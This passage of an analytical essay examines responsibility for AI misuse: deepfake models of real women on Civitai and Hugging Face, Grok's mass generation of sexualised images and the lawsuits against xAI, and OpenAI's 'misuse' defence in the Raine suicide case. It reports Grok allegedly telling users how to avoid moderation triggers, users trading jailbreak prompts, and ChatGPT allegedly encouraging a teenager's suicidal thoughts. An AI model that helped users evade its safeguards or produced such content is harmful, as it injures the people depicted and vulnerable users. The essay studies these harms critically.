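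The hosting sites had written rules. Hugging Face forbade sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and any content published without such consent. Civitai declared that everyone has a right to their own likeness and banned images of real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but until May 2025 it allowed models of real people. A model of an actress complied with the rules as long as the sample pictures on its page showed her dressed. Civitai regulated what visitors saw on its pages, although the harm came from what they did with the models they downloaded.

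### Counting the models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected all 34,439 models that creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. The models had been downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. A preliminary check suggested that nearly all were for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Creators often applied the tag to people who were not especially famous. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers.

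They then examined 15,349 models across the two sites, judging each by its name and description. All were adapted from Stable Diffusion or from Flux, a newer family of image models. About 2,080 depicted a real person, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Women made up 96 per cent of the people depicted. No model page they examined mentioned consent, so nearly all of these models on Hugging Face probably broke its rules, while many of those on Civitai did not.

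Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images with the models, so they cannot say how many people used them for pornography. Creators had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". The low figure may mean that most users wanted innocent pictures, or that creators avoided words that would attract a moderator. Some descriptions left little doubt that the models were meant for sexual images. One creator, whose model depicted an adult-film performer, explained that the training pictures had been explicit and that the results would be too.

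In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied Civitai as a whole, using data on more than 40 million images and about 231,000 models. They found 33,804 models that carried the site's marker for a real person. This is close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues, but both counts depend on labels supplied by Civitai or its users, so neither is a full check on the other. Wagner and Cetinic used language models to identify 8,243 of the people depicted. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among the women. This method works only for people with a public record, so it would have missed a classmate or a former girlfriend.

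The share of Civitai's images labelled "not safe for work" (NSFW) rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. The term usually refers to sexual or other adult material, but here it seems to cover everything above the site's mildest rating, so the figure doesn't mean that 80 per cent were pornographic. Wagner and Cetinic attribute the trend partly to Civitai's rewards. Users could tip creators in a virtual currency called Buzz, and the site ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. The money can't have been much of a motive, because Hawkins and colleagues put all the tips for celebrity models at roughly $1,500. The leaderboard matters more to the question of responsibility, because ranking people by their success in making these models goes beyond storing files.

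### Whether design makes a difference

One reading of the neutrality claim is that a tool's design does not affect how it is used. If that were true, misuse would not vary with developers' choices about training data and safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues provide two sets of figures relevant to this.

For video, they took every general-purpose model family released on Hugging Face since 2024 that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, which gave them ten. They searched for the names in three general and three adult forums on Reddit, on Civitai, and on a site that preserves models removed from Civitai. They then divided each model's share of the adult results by its share of the others. A ratio above 1 means the model is more prominent in adult material than elsewhere.

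| Model | Share on general forums | Share on adult forums | Ratio on forums | Ratio for adapted models on Civitai and the archive | Licence forbids non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 | 1.50 | No |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 1.90 | 0.89 | Yes |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0.70 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1% | 4.7% | 0.46 | No data | Yes |
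| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7% | 2.3% | 0.30 | 0.71 | Yes |
| CogVideoX | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.85 | No |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.33 | No |
| Cosmos | 6.0% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.83 | Yes |
| SeedVR2 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.82 | No |

Two models, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, account for 86 per cent of the results on the adult forums but only 40 per cent on the general ones. Kamachee and colleagues also say that HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are used disproportionately for sexual content. That is harder to accept, because each exceeds 1 on only one of the three measures. For HunyuanVideo, that measure is a count of videos on Civitai, which the table omits.

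The choice of model does seem to matter to people who make sexual videos, but this doesn't show that safeguards explain their choice. Wan has the highest ratio on the forums, yet its developer, Alibaba, is one of the few to report filtering sexual material out of its training data, albeit in one sentence. The maker of Mochi 1 reported no safeguards, and hardly anyone on the adult forums discusses the model. People may choose Wan because it produces better video or is easier to run.

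Forum searches are also a rough guide to abuse. Kamachee and colleagues could not ethically or legally search for non-consensual images, so they assumed that a model's use for sexual material in general tracks its use for abuse. Some of that material shows consenting adults or nobody real. The searches count posts rather than videos or victims, and a post may be a complaint that the model doesn't work. Short search terms such as "mochi" and "Cosmos" may bring up posts about something else. The forums were in English, although some of the models come from China.

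Stable Diffusion is a better test because a single company changed how it filtered its training data. Stability AI trained the first generation on largely unfiltered internet images, which included pornography and some child abuse material. For version 2.0, in November 2022, it filtered out adult content. Users complained, and Stability AI appears to have dropped the filtering for its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023, though it published no details. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people on Civitai had done with each generation.

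| Generation | Search results for sexual images | Adapted models tagged NSFW | NSFW models for each other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The first generation has about 199 times as many NSFW models as the second. The last column implies that people also made about 81 times as many models that aren't NSFW from the first generation, roughly 75,700 compared with 930. The lower proportion of NSFW models in the second generation accounts for only a further factor of about 2.4. Most of the fall happened because people abandoned the second generation for all purposes, including landscapes and cartoons.

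The filter may have driven users away. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual content. But others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, so the filter was not the only cause. Anyone who disliked the filter could go back to the first generation, which remained available. Filtering almost completely kept version 2 from being used for the abuse, but it may have prevented little abuse overall. It would probably have prevented more in August 2022, when users had no comparable open model to go back to.

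Wagner and Cetinic tested the influence of design more directly. They prompted the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai with only the word "woman", then only "man". The women were mostly naked, and the men often wore professional clothes. The contrast was stronger than in the Stable Diffusion models on which most of the ten are based. They used only one picture per word, which can illustrate the contrast but not measure it. Still, nobody had asked for nudity, so the user's intentions can't explain it.

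These findings suggest that design has some influence, but whether a developer is to blame also depends on what it could foresee and prevent. By 2025 a developer of video models could almost certainly foresee sexual misuse, because people had already misused image models in this way. It is less clear that a developer could prevent it, since a skilled person can undo the effect of filtering, and a model needs much the same abilities to produce lawful adult material as abusive material. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many offenders are teenagers with little skill, whom even modest obstacles may stop. They draw a comparison with online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it instead, but it shows that many people give up on something they could still find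 with more effort.

### Licences that forbid listed uses

Some developers try to control misuse through the licence. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lets anyone use, change and share a model except for listed purposes. The version that came with Stable Diffusion bars, among other things, exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on an adapted model must impose the same restrictions. Ehmke, who collected the excuses of open-source developers, wrote the Hippocratic License in 2019 for software of any kind. It forbids uses that violate human rights as defined in the United Nations' Universal Declaration.

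Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted RAIL licences by the end of 2023. That number overstates how many people chose one, because a hobbyist who adapts Stable Diffusion inherits its licence.

These licences are hard to enforce. The developer has to learn of the breach, identify an anonymous user and go to court, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's parameters. The woman in the picture is usually not a party to the licence. There is no well-known case of a developer successfully suing someone for a forbidden use of an image model, and Kamachee and colleagues call such terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. Their video figures show no sign of deterrence either. On the forums, the median ratio is 0.46 for the five models whose licences forbid non-consensual intimate images and 0.05 for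 the other five. A strong deterrent should have had some visible effect, although ten models is a very small sample and the licences don't forbid consensual adult material.

A licence can still have effects outside court. A company with a legal department will usually obey it, and a hosting site can cite a breach as grounds for removing a model. The licence can also benefit the developer more than anyone else, by providing written proof that the abuse was against its wishes. Judging whether a licence serves to limit abuse or to protect the developer would require seeing how the developer responds to reported breaches.

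The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects to these licences on principle. Its definition says that a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, which is close to the free software movement's Freedom 0. In 2019 it publicly asked Ehmke to remove wording that might lead people to think the Hippocratic License was open source. The rule also has a practical purpose. Without it, one author might ban weapons makers and another might ban abortion clinics. A product may contain hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, somebody would have to check them all and work out what the vaguer items meant.

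This is a good argument against putting such terms on a library that goes into thousands of products. It is weaker for a photorealistic image generator, which people often run by itself. The objection is also partly about the name "open source". The Open Source Initiative can't stop anyone from using a restrictive licence, but developers who want to call a model open source, as many do, have to give up the restrictions.

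### What the people who adapt models want

*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who adapt and share image models, nearly all as a hobby. Twelve agreed that hosting sites should ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they weren't sure they could vouch for their own models. They did not know what the original developer had put into the model they started from, and they could not see what users did with their adapted versions. One creator said he tried to avoid harmful training data and wrote clear documentation, but added, "I can't control how every user plays it". Another had come across pornography that people had made with his model against his wishes.

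The hobbyists' position is more reasonable than that of a developer with a legal department and research staff, since a hobbyist has no practical way to inspect a model made by someone else. Some creators were less conscientious. One said that "ethics are boring" and that creators wanted to attract audiences, who wanted offensive pictures.

The interviewees wanted rules that spell out which training images are acceptable, and said they had no official way to check whether a model they built on was safe. They also wanted to trace what people did with their models and to block those who misused them. Tracing could work when people run a model on the hosting site's servers, but not once they have downloaded it. Some interviewees suggested a single licence agreed among governments, large companies, hosting sites and creators, and some wanted fair warning before a site changed its rules.

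Much of this would also protect the creators' own interests. They wanted credit, ownership and perhaps an income, although several had collected training pictures from the internet without clear permission. Their private communities punished members who copied one another's models, and one interviewee said nobody serious would risk being flagged by the community. Yet these communities did not strictly enforce rules against models that could do explicit harm, unless the harm affected a member. They can evidently enforce a norm when they care about it. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about responsible development, so creators in general may well care less about it.

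### Payment companies and Civitai's rules

Civitai has changed its behaviour more because of its suppliers than because of its principles. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an early case in which the company that supplied Civitai's computing power imposed a filter on all the images it generated for the site. A Civitai community manager told users that the filter was "very conservative" and would probably block harmless pictures.

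In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor was not satisfied, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were to stop on 23 May, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships.

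Civitai then banned all models and images of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site attributed the decision partly to new laws in America and Europe, and quotes its announcement, which also called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as compliance, not as a response to ethical concerns. The site had said it believed in people's right to their own likeness while hosting tens of thousands of models that ignored that right, and it banned them when its income was at stake.

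Payment companies achieved in a few weeks what two and a half years of complaints had not, but they are poorly suited to protecting the public interest. They answer to nobody for these decisions, and they push out lawful material along with the abuse. Under the same pressure, Tensor.Art, a rival site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models as well as models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

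After the ban, users moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Other copies survive on archive sites and private computers, but someone looking for a model of a particular woman now has to search harder and may not find one.

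Civitai changed again in April 2026, when it split into civitai.com for general audiences and civitai.red for adult material, largely because of pressure from payment companies, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement for a competitor, says the adult site takes only cryptocurrency. If that is right, card companies have lost their leverage over the adult site, where they had most reason to use it.

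### Hugging Face runs the tools as well

According to Kamachee and colleagues, the models that moved to Hugging Face broke its rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months after people asked for their removal. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there with file names that explicitly identified them as tools for making pornographic images of famous women. A site with millions of models can't inspect each by hand, but explicit file names should be easy to notice.

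Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that let anyone run a model in a web browser without installing it. Because the company also supplies the apps' computing power, it has far more control over misuse than the leaders of the face-swapping project did. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the European non-profit AI Forensics, audited the most popular Spaces in June 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that only 3 per cent contained any code to check the images they produced, and none checked what users asked for. The audit used a language model to read the code, so it may have missed some safeguards. In a separate test, seven of nine leading image editors complied with a plain request to undress an invented woman.

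Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests. The researchers classified 73 per cent as sexual, and 83 per cent of those (about six in ten of all requests) were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 per cent concerned a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved a recognisable person, so most of the people were not famous, although some of the pictures may have been artificial.

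They regard 73 per cent as a minimum, because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual uses. That is doubtful, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, which would count as a new request. Mainstream chatbots also refuse such requests, as Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, so people who want fake nudes may gather on sites that allow them. If so, the missing safeguards attract abusers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hugging Face is merely the industry's "neutral plumbing", as Stan puts it.

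Bouchaud and Semenzin want Hugging Face to moderate the tools, though they don't accuse it of making them. In August, AI Forensics tried out a prototype for doing so. According to the project's page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the prototype automatically tested Spaces and identified those that could produce such images. If a small non-profit can do this from outside, Hugging Face can't easily argue that checking is impractical.

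In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a ban on "nudification" apps, planned to start on 2 December. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers systems without reasonable safeguards against nudified images as well as systems designed to make them, so it might apply to a general image editor. It may therefore reach tools on Hugging Face, although Stan reports the argument that it will miss the problem because those tools don't have to be apps. If it does reach them, a regulator would have to decide whether the duty to add safeguards falls on the company that trained the model, the volunteer who built the Space, or Hugging Face.

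## Grok's sexualised images and the company that sued its users

It is fairly clear that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the one that could have added safeguards to its chatbot Grok. xAI trained the model, ran it as an online service and owned X, the social network where many of its pictures appeared. When someone makes a fake with Stable Diffusion, a developer, a hosting site and an app's owner share that work. The only other party in Grok's case was the user, whom xAI blamed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

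xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a later lawsuit by the state of Virginia, which OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes. A user of X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version. Many people asked for women, and some for children, in bikinis or with fewer clothes still. Musk had Grok put his own head on a picture of an actor in a bikini and commented "perfect", as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recalls. A joke at his own expense hurt nobody, but it advertised what the tool would do.

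The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok had generated. From this it estimated that users had made and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The estimate for children implies about 100 such pictures in the sample (20,000 × 23,000 ÷ 4,600,000), so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. The low end of that range is still more than 18,000 pictures, though judging the age of a person in an artificial picture adds more uncertainty.

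In January xAI restricted some image features to paying users. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations. California's attorney general also opened one, according to MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026). On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on X could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI also blocked users from generating images of people in such clothing "where it's illegal". In February Reuters journalists tested the new limits and found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

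### Who the company says did wrong

Musk responded to the first reports about children by warning that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences". The company also blamed users in November, when Virginia and Oregon sued it. It called sexual images of minors abhorrent and said that the people who made them had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company has also answered three private lawsuits by saying that users, not xAI, generated the pictures.

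In Bandura's terms, this is displacement of responsibility rather than attribution of blame, because the company accuses its customers, not the women and children in the pictures. Much of what the company says is still true. Users chose the photographs and typed the requests, some committed serious crimes, and some worked hard to get round the safeguards. Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, requests worded to defeat a model's restrictions, but also that the company was slow to respond.

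But a user who tags a chatbot in a public reply and asks for a bikini is hardly circumventing anything, and neither were the journalists who told Grok that their subjects had refused consent. Virginia's investigators allege that Grok even told users they could escape moderation by avoiding the words that triggered it, which would mean the product was helping people do what the company now accuses them of.

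The company's other defence is that it promptly tightened its protections. It says that classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden, now screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every result. That may well be true, but it does not answer the lawsuits, which mostly concern what the company did the previous winter. It is also a strong claim about the company's control over Grok, because if it checks every image, any abusive image that reaches a user has passed its checks.

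### Suing a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Harwood had been under arrest since February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026). xAI alleges that he breached its terms of service by uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children and trying to turn them into explicit fakes. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI also accuses him of writing prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. Stanciuc believes that no AI company had previously sued a user over its own system's output. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (AsiaOne, 2026) counts at least three such cases brought by xAI by late November.

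xAI wants damages and an order barring Harwood from Grok for good. According to Techdirt, it also relies on an indemnity clause, a term under which users promise to cover the company's losses. On that basis, Harwood would have to reimburse xAI for the cost of lawsuits brought by the people in his pictures.

An indemnity determines whether the company or its customer ultimately pays. The victims never agreed to it, and it has no bearing on whether xAI was careless towards them. The customer may also be unable to pay. If a court awarded a victim $1 million against xAI and Harwood had $50,000, the company would still bear the other $950,000. The suit is also unlikely to deter many people, since anyone not deterred by a long prison sentence will probably not worry about a civil claim.

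The complaint also describes more important enforcement. By July, xAI said, it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. It attributed at least 244 arrests to those reports. Catching suspected offenders benefits the public, and a developer whose model runs on other people's computers could not have done it.

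Oregon disputes how useful the reports were. It alleges that of more than 135,000 reports xAI had made since 2025, fewer than 13,500 initially gave investigators enough information to act on. One of the private plaintiffs makes a similar complaint. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11. She says xAI's report included only the original photograph, and that the company did not answer when police asked for the generated images and the data that would have identified him. If that is right, xAI failed at the kind of enforcement it cites in its own favour.

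### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits on 23 November 2026. Both suits focus on Grok's design and marketing, with little about users' motives. Virginia alleges that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals, and that it promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. The state also points out that xAI had advertised from the start that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

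A company that advertises its product as the one that doesn't refuse can foresee that it will attract customers whom its competitors have turned away. The woman whose stepfather made the 7,000 images alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If Grok had refused him, he might have used a free image model such as Stable Diffusion. Her class action also names that model's developer, Stability AI, according to *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026). But installing a free model takes some effort, while Grok was already in an app he could open on his phone.

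Virginia also quotes the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before any conversation begins. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was under age. There is a respectable reason for this, since chatbots often refuse harmless requests over a single suspicious word, and plenty of people call a woman of 30 a girl. Being too trusting in a written conversation often does little harm. But when a stranger uploads a photograph of somebody who looks 15 and asks for less clothing, the person in the photograph suffers all the harm if the assumption of good intent is wrong.

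Comparing Grok with its competitors answers the excuse that nothing could have been done. Virginia says most major AI developers had designed their products so that they could not produce sexualised images at all. Oregon lists the protections it considers standard, including adversarial testing before release, filters on prompts and results, outside evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks users develop. Musk might reply that a blanket refusal also denies adults lawful erotica. He wrote on 14 January that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity, but only of imaginary adults (post reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

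The developer of an open-weight model can't easily separate lawful nudity from abuse, but a hosted service can do so more easily because it can treat uploaded photographs differently from written descriptions. It could let users describe an imaginary nude but refuse to undress anyone in a photograph. The rule would be imperfect, since some uploaded faces will be artificial and some written prompts will name a real actress, but it would cover most of the abuse that the states describe.

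None of these allegations has been tested at trial. Both complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they don't independently confirm those reports. Both attorneys general are elected Democrats suing a prominent political opponent, but a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general had also raised concerns in a January letter to xAI. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, the group acknowledged that "bad actors" were involved and that other AI products had similar problems, but thought Grok deserved special attention because of how xAI had designed it.

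Some of Oregon's figures are also ambiguous. The state treats a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, as evidence of weak safeguards. The rise could reflect more abuse, but it could also reflect a company searching more thoroughly, and X reports a lot of material unrelated to Grok.

### A guilty user and a responsible company

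Even if everything xAI alleges about Harwood is true, xAI could still have done wrong, because a user's full guilt doesn't clear the company. If a storage company leaves its gate unlocked after three burglaries, the fourth burglar is entirely guilty of burglary, but the customers still have a legitimate complaint against the company, even if a notice on the gate forbids theft. In one of the private lawsuits, blaming users could not answer the claim at all. A survivor of child sexual abuse in California alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse, and only the company chooses the training data.

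The company differs most from the developers of downloadable tools in its control over Grok. The leaders of the face-swapping project could not see most of what people did with their program, and could not change a copy once someone had it. Every request to Grok passes through the company's system, so the company can refuse a request, record who made it, suspend the account, or change the rules for everyone on the same day. It can also switch the feature off until a safeguard is ready. It owns the network where people posted the results, so it could remove them. Oregon says nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children found in the January count were still publicly accessible a week or more later.

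The restriction to paying users shows that xAI could change access quickly when it wanted to. Virginia argues that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". That is slightly unfair, since a payment card makes a user easier to identify and a price puts off casual abusers. But the restriction didn't change which edits Grok would make, so a paying user could still have it undress a colleague in an image.

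A developer can have control over a tool without being able to prevent every misuse. If users make a million abusive requests and a filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 still succeed, and each may be disastrous for somebody. A court that treated every failure as negligence would set a standard no image service could meet. But the January figures don't look like the occasional failures of a good filter. About 65 per cent of the pictures in the estimate were sexualised. Some of those may have shown imaginary people, but the proportion suggests that Grok was usually doing what its developer permitted.

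Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is suing the company in London's High Court for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, after users had Grok make sexualised images of her. In its written defence, dated 29 October, the company says it did not breach her data rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato replies that the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls.

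If Asato is right about the rewriting, the company's argument is much weaker than it sounds, because the company's system would have added some of the obscenity to the user's idea. The phrase about prompts has a technical purpose, because European data protection law places its main duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data.

The company also argues that images any sensible person would recognise as artificial cannot invade someone's privacy. It removed those that broke its terms, including a video depicting Asato being drugged before an assault, and left others up because they were obviously fictitious. This is a legal version of the face-swapping community's argument about sceptical viewers, and it has the same weakness, because Asato is not complaining that anyone was deceived.

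### OpenAI's "misuse" defence

OpenAI has also pointed to a user's conduct, in a case where the victim was the user. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to the article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

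OpenAI responded in November 2025 that, to the extent the harm could be attributed to any cause, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it. The company cited its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The user OpenAI holds responsible here is the person who died, so its argument comes closer to blaming the victim than anything xAI has said about Harwood. Still, "misuse" is a standard defence in American product cases, and lawyers who left it out might lose the right to rely on it. OpenAI also took on some of the problem itself. On the day the Raines sued, it published a plan to improve its safeguards for people in distress, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

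The misuse plea has two problems. First, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and a company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently thought of that use. The same would apply to xAI's rule against "nudifying real persons", if the rule was in force in December 2025. Second, calling the death the result of misuse treats it as use harm, as though ChatGPT had worked properly and the boy had misused it. If the chatbot discouraged a suicidal boy from talking to his parents, it was not doing what OpenAI wanted it to do for any user. That would be implementation harm, which only the developer can fix.

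The Raines also argue that OpenAI had control, alleging that it blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The comparison is not quite fair, because a refusal does little harm to someone who wants song lyrics, while a suicidal person may be worse off if the conversation ends. OpenAI could have taken other steps, such as bringing in a human or alerting a parent, and a court may have to decide which were reasonable.

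In another case, over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because OpenAI holds the conversations on its own servers, it has to explain why it did not notice, which a developer of downloadable software would not have to do. It could reasonably answer that most users would not want it to read everything they write.

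No court has yet ruled on whether Adam Raine's conduct excuses OpenAI. In January 2026 a judge combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits. Lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

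### What outside pressure has changed

Governments got xAI to act within weeks. The company had marketed Grok's permissiveness for two years, but it restricted image editing about a fortnight after the flood of sexualised images began, while two countries were blocking the service and several others were investigating. The changes were incomplete. Virginia alleges that people could still make sexualised images through Grok's separate app and website, and the Reuters test in February also supports the conclusion that gaps remained. The best count of the images stops on 8 January, before the main restrictions, so it can't show how far they reduced the abuse.

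The phrase "where it's illegal" tied the safeguard to each country's law, so a woman's protection depended on the user's location rather than her consent. This suggests that the company acted because of the law, since a company that accepted responsibility for the harm would have had no reason to draw the line there. The phrase also implies that new laws will produce new safeguards, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to change the company's behaviour.

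Consumer protection law was the quickest legal option in the United States because every state already had it. Baltimore used a city ordinance against xAI in March, and in October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over what they called unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and hid the risks, but a developer could reduce its exposure to such a claim by promising less, without making its product any safer. Oregon goes further by arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable practice. If a court agrees, the product's design will matter regardless of what the advertising said.

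The penalties depend almost entirely on how a court counts violations. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. If the court found 50 misleading statements and counted each once, the maximum would be $125,000, which is negligible for a company of this size. If it counted one violation for each of a million account holders, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Oregon's limit is $25,000 per violation. Both states are also seeking court orders, which could matter more than the money because they can require changes to the product and stay in force for years.

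Asato's claim would protect fewer people if it succeeded. She wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, and the company denies she is entitled to them. The judgment could still set a precedent, because her claim is one of the first to test whether a developer is liable for an AI system's design. But most victims don't have her position as a member of Parliament, and few can afford to sue in the High Court for an order that protects only themselves.

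The European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it applies even if no victim sues and no company has broken a promise. If Bouchaud and Semenzin read its scope correctly, a general chatbot such as Grok could break the law by lacking reasonable safeguards, even if every user who abused it had violated the terms of service. Blaming users would then do little to protect a company legally, although regulators still have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

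The ban is only a few days old, and there is no evidence yet of whether it works. If the company filters only requests from Europe, as its January wording suggests it may, a user in Texas could still ask Grok to undress a woman in Dublin in a photo and post the result where her colleagues will see it.

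## Military targeting, from Google's Maven contract to Claude

xAI could read every request that people sent to Grok. A company that supplies AI to an army usually sees far less of what its customer does, because the work is secret and runs on the army's own networks.

The American military's Project Maven has put several companies in this position. The Pentagon started it in April 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Kevin Baker tells the project's history in *Kill Chain*, an essay in Artificial Bureaucracy that The Guardian published in revised form in March 2026. According to Baker, Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, said analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. Shanahan wanted software to watch the video instead, and Google took a contract to help.

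### What Google told its staff

Google's job was to adapt computer vision software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. The company said publicly that the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured worried employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. She also described the contract as small, at $9 million, though emails obtained by reporters showed that Google's sales staff hoped for as much as $250 million a year. In another email, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud business's chief scientist for AI, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the contract, warning that the press would seize on weaponised AI.

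Greene's assurances were probably accurate but incomplete. Software that finds a lorry in a video does not fire at it, but somebody has to find the lorry before anyone can attack it. Google would have no say in what happened after that.

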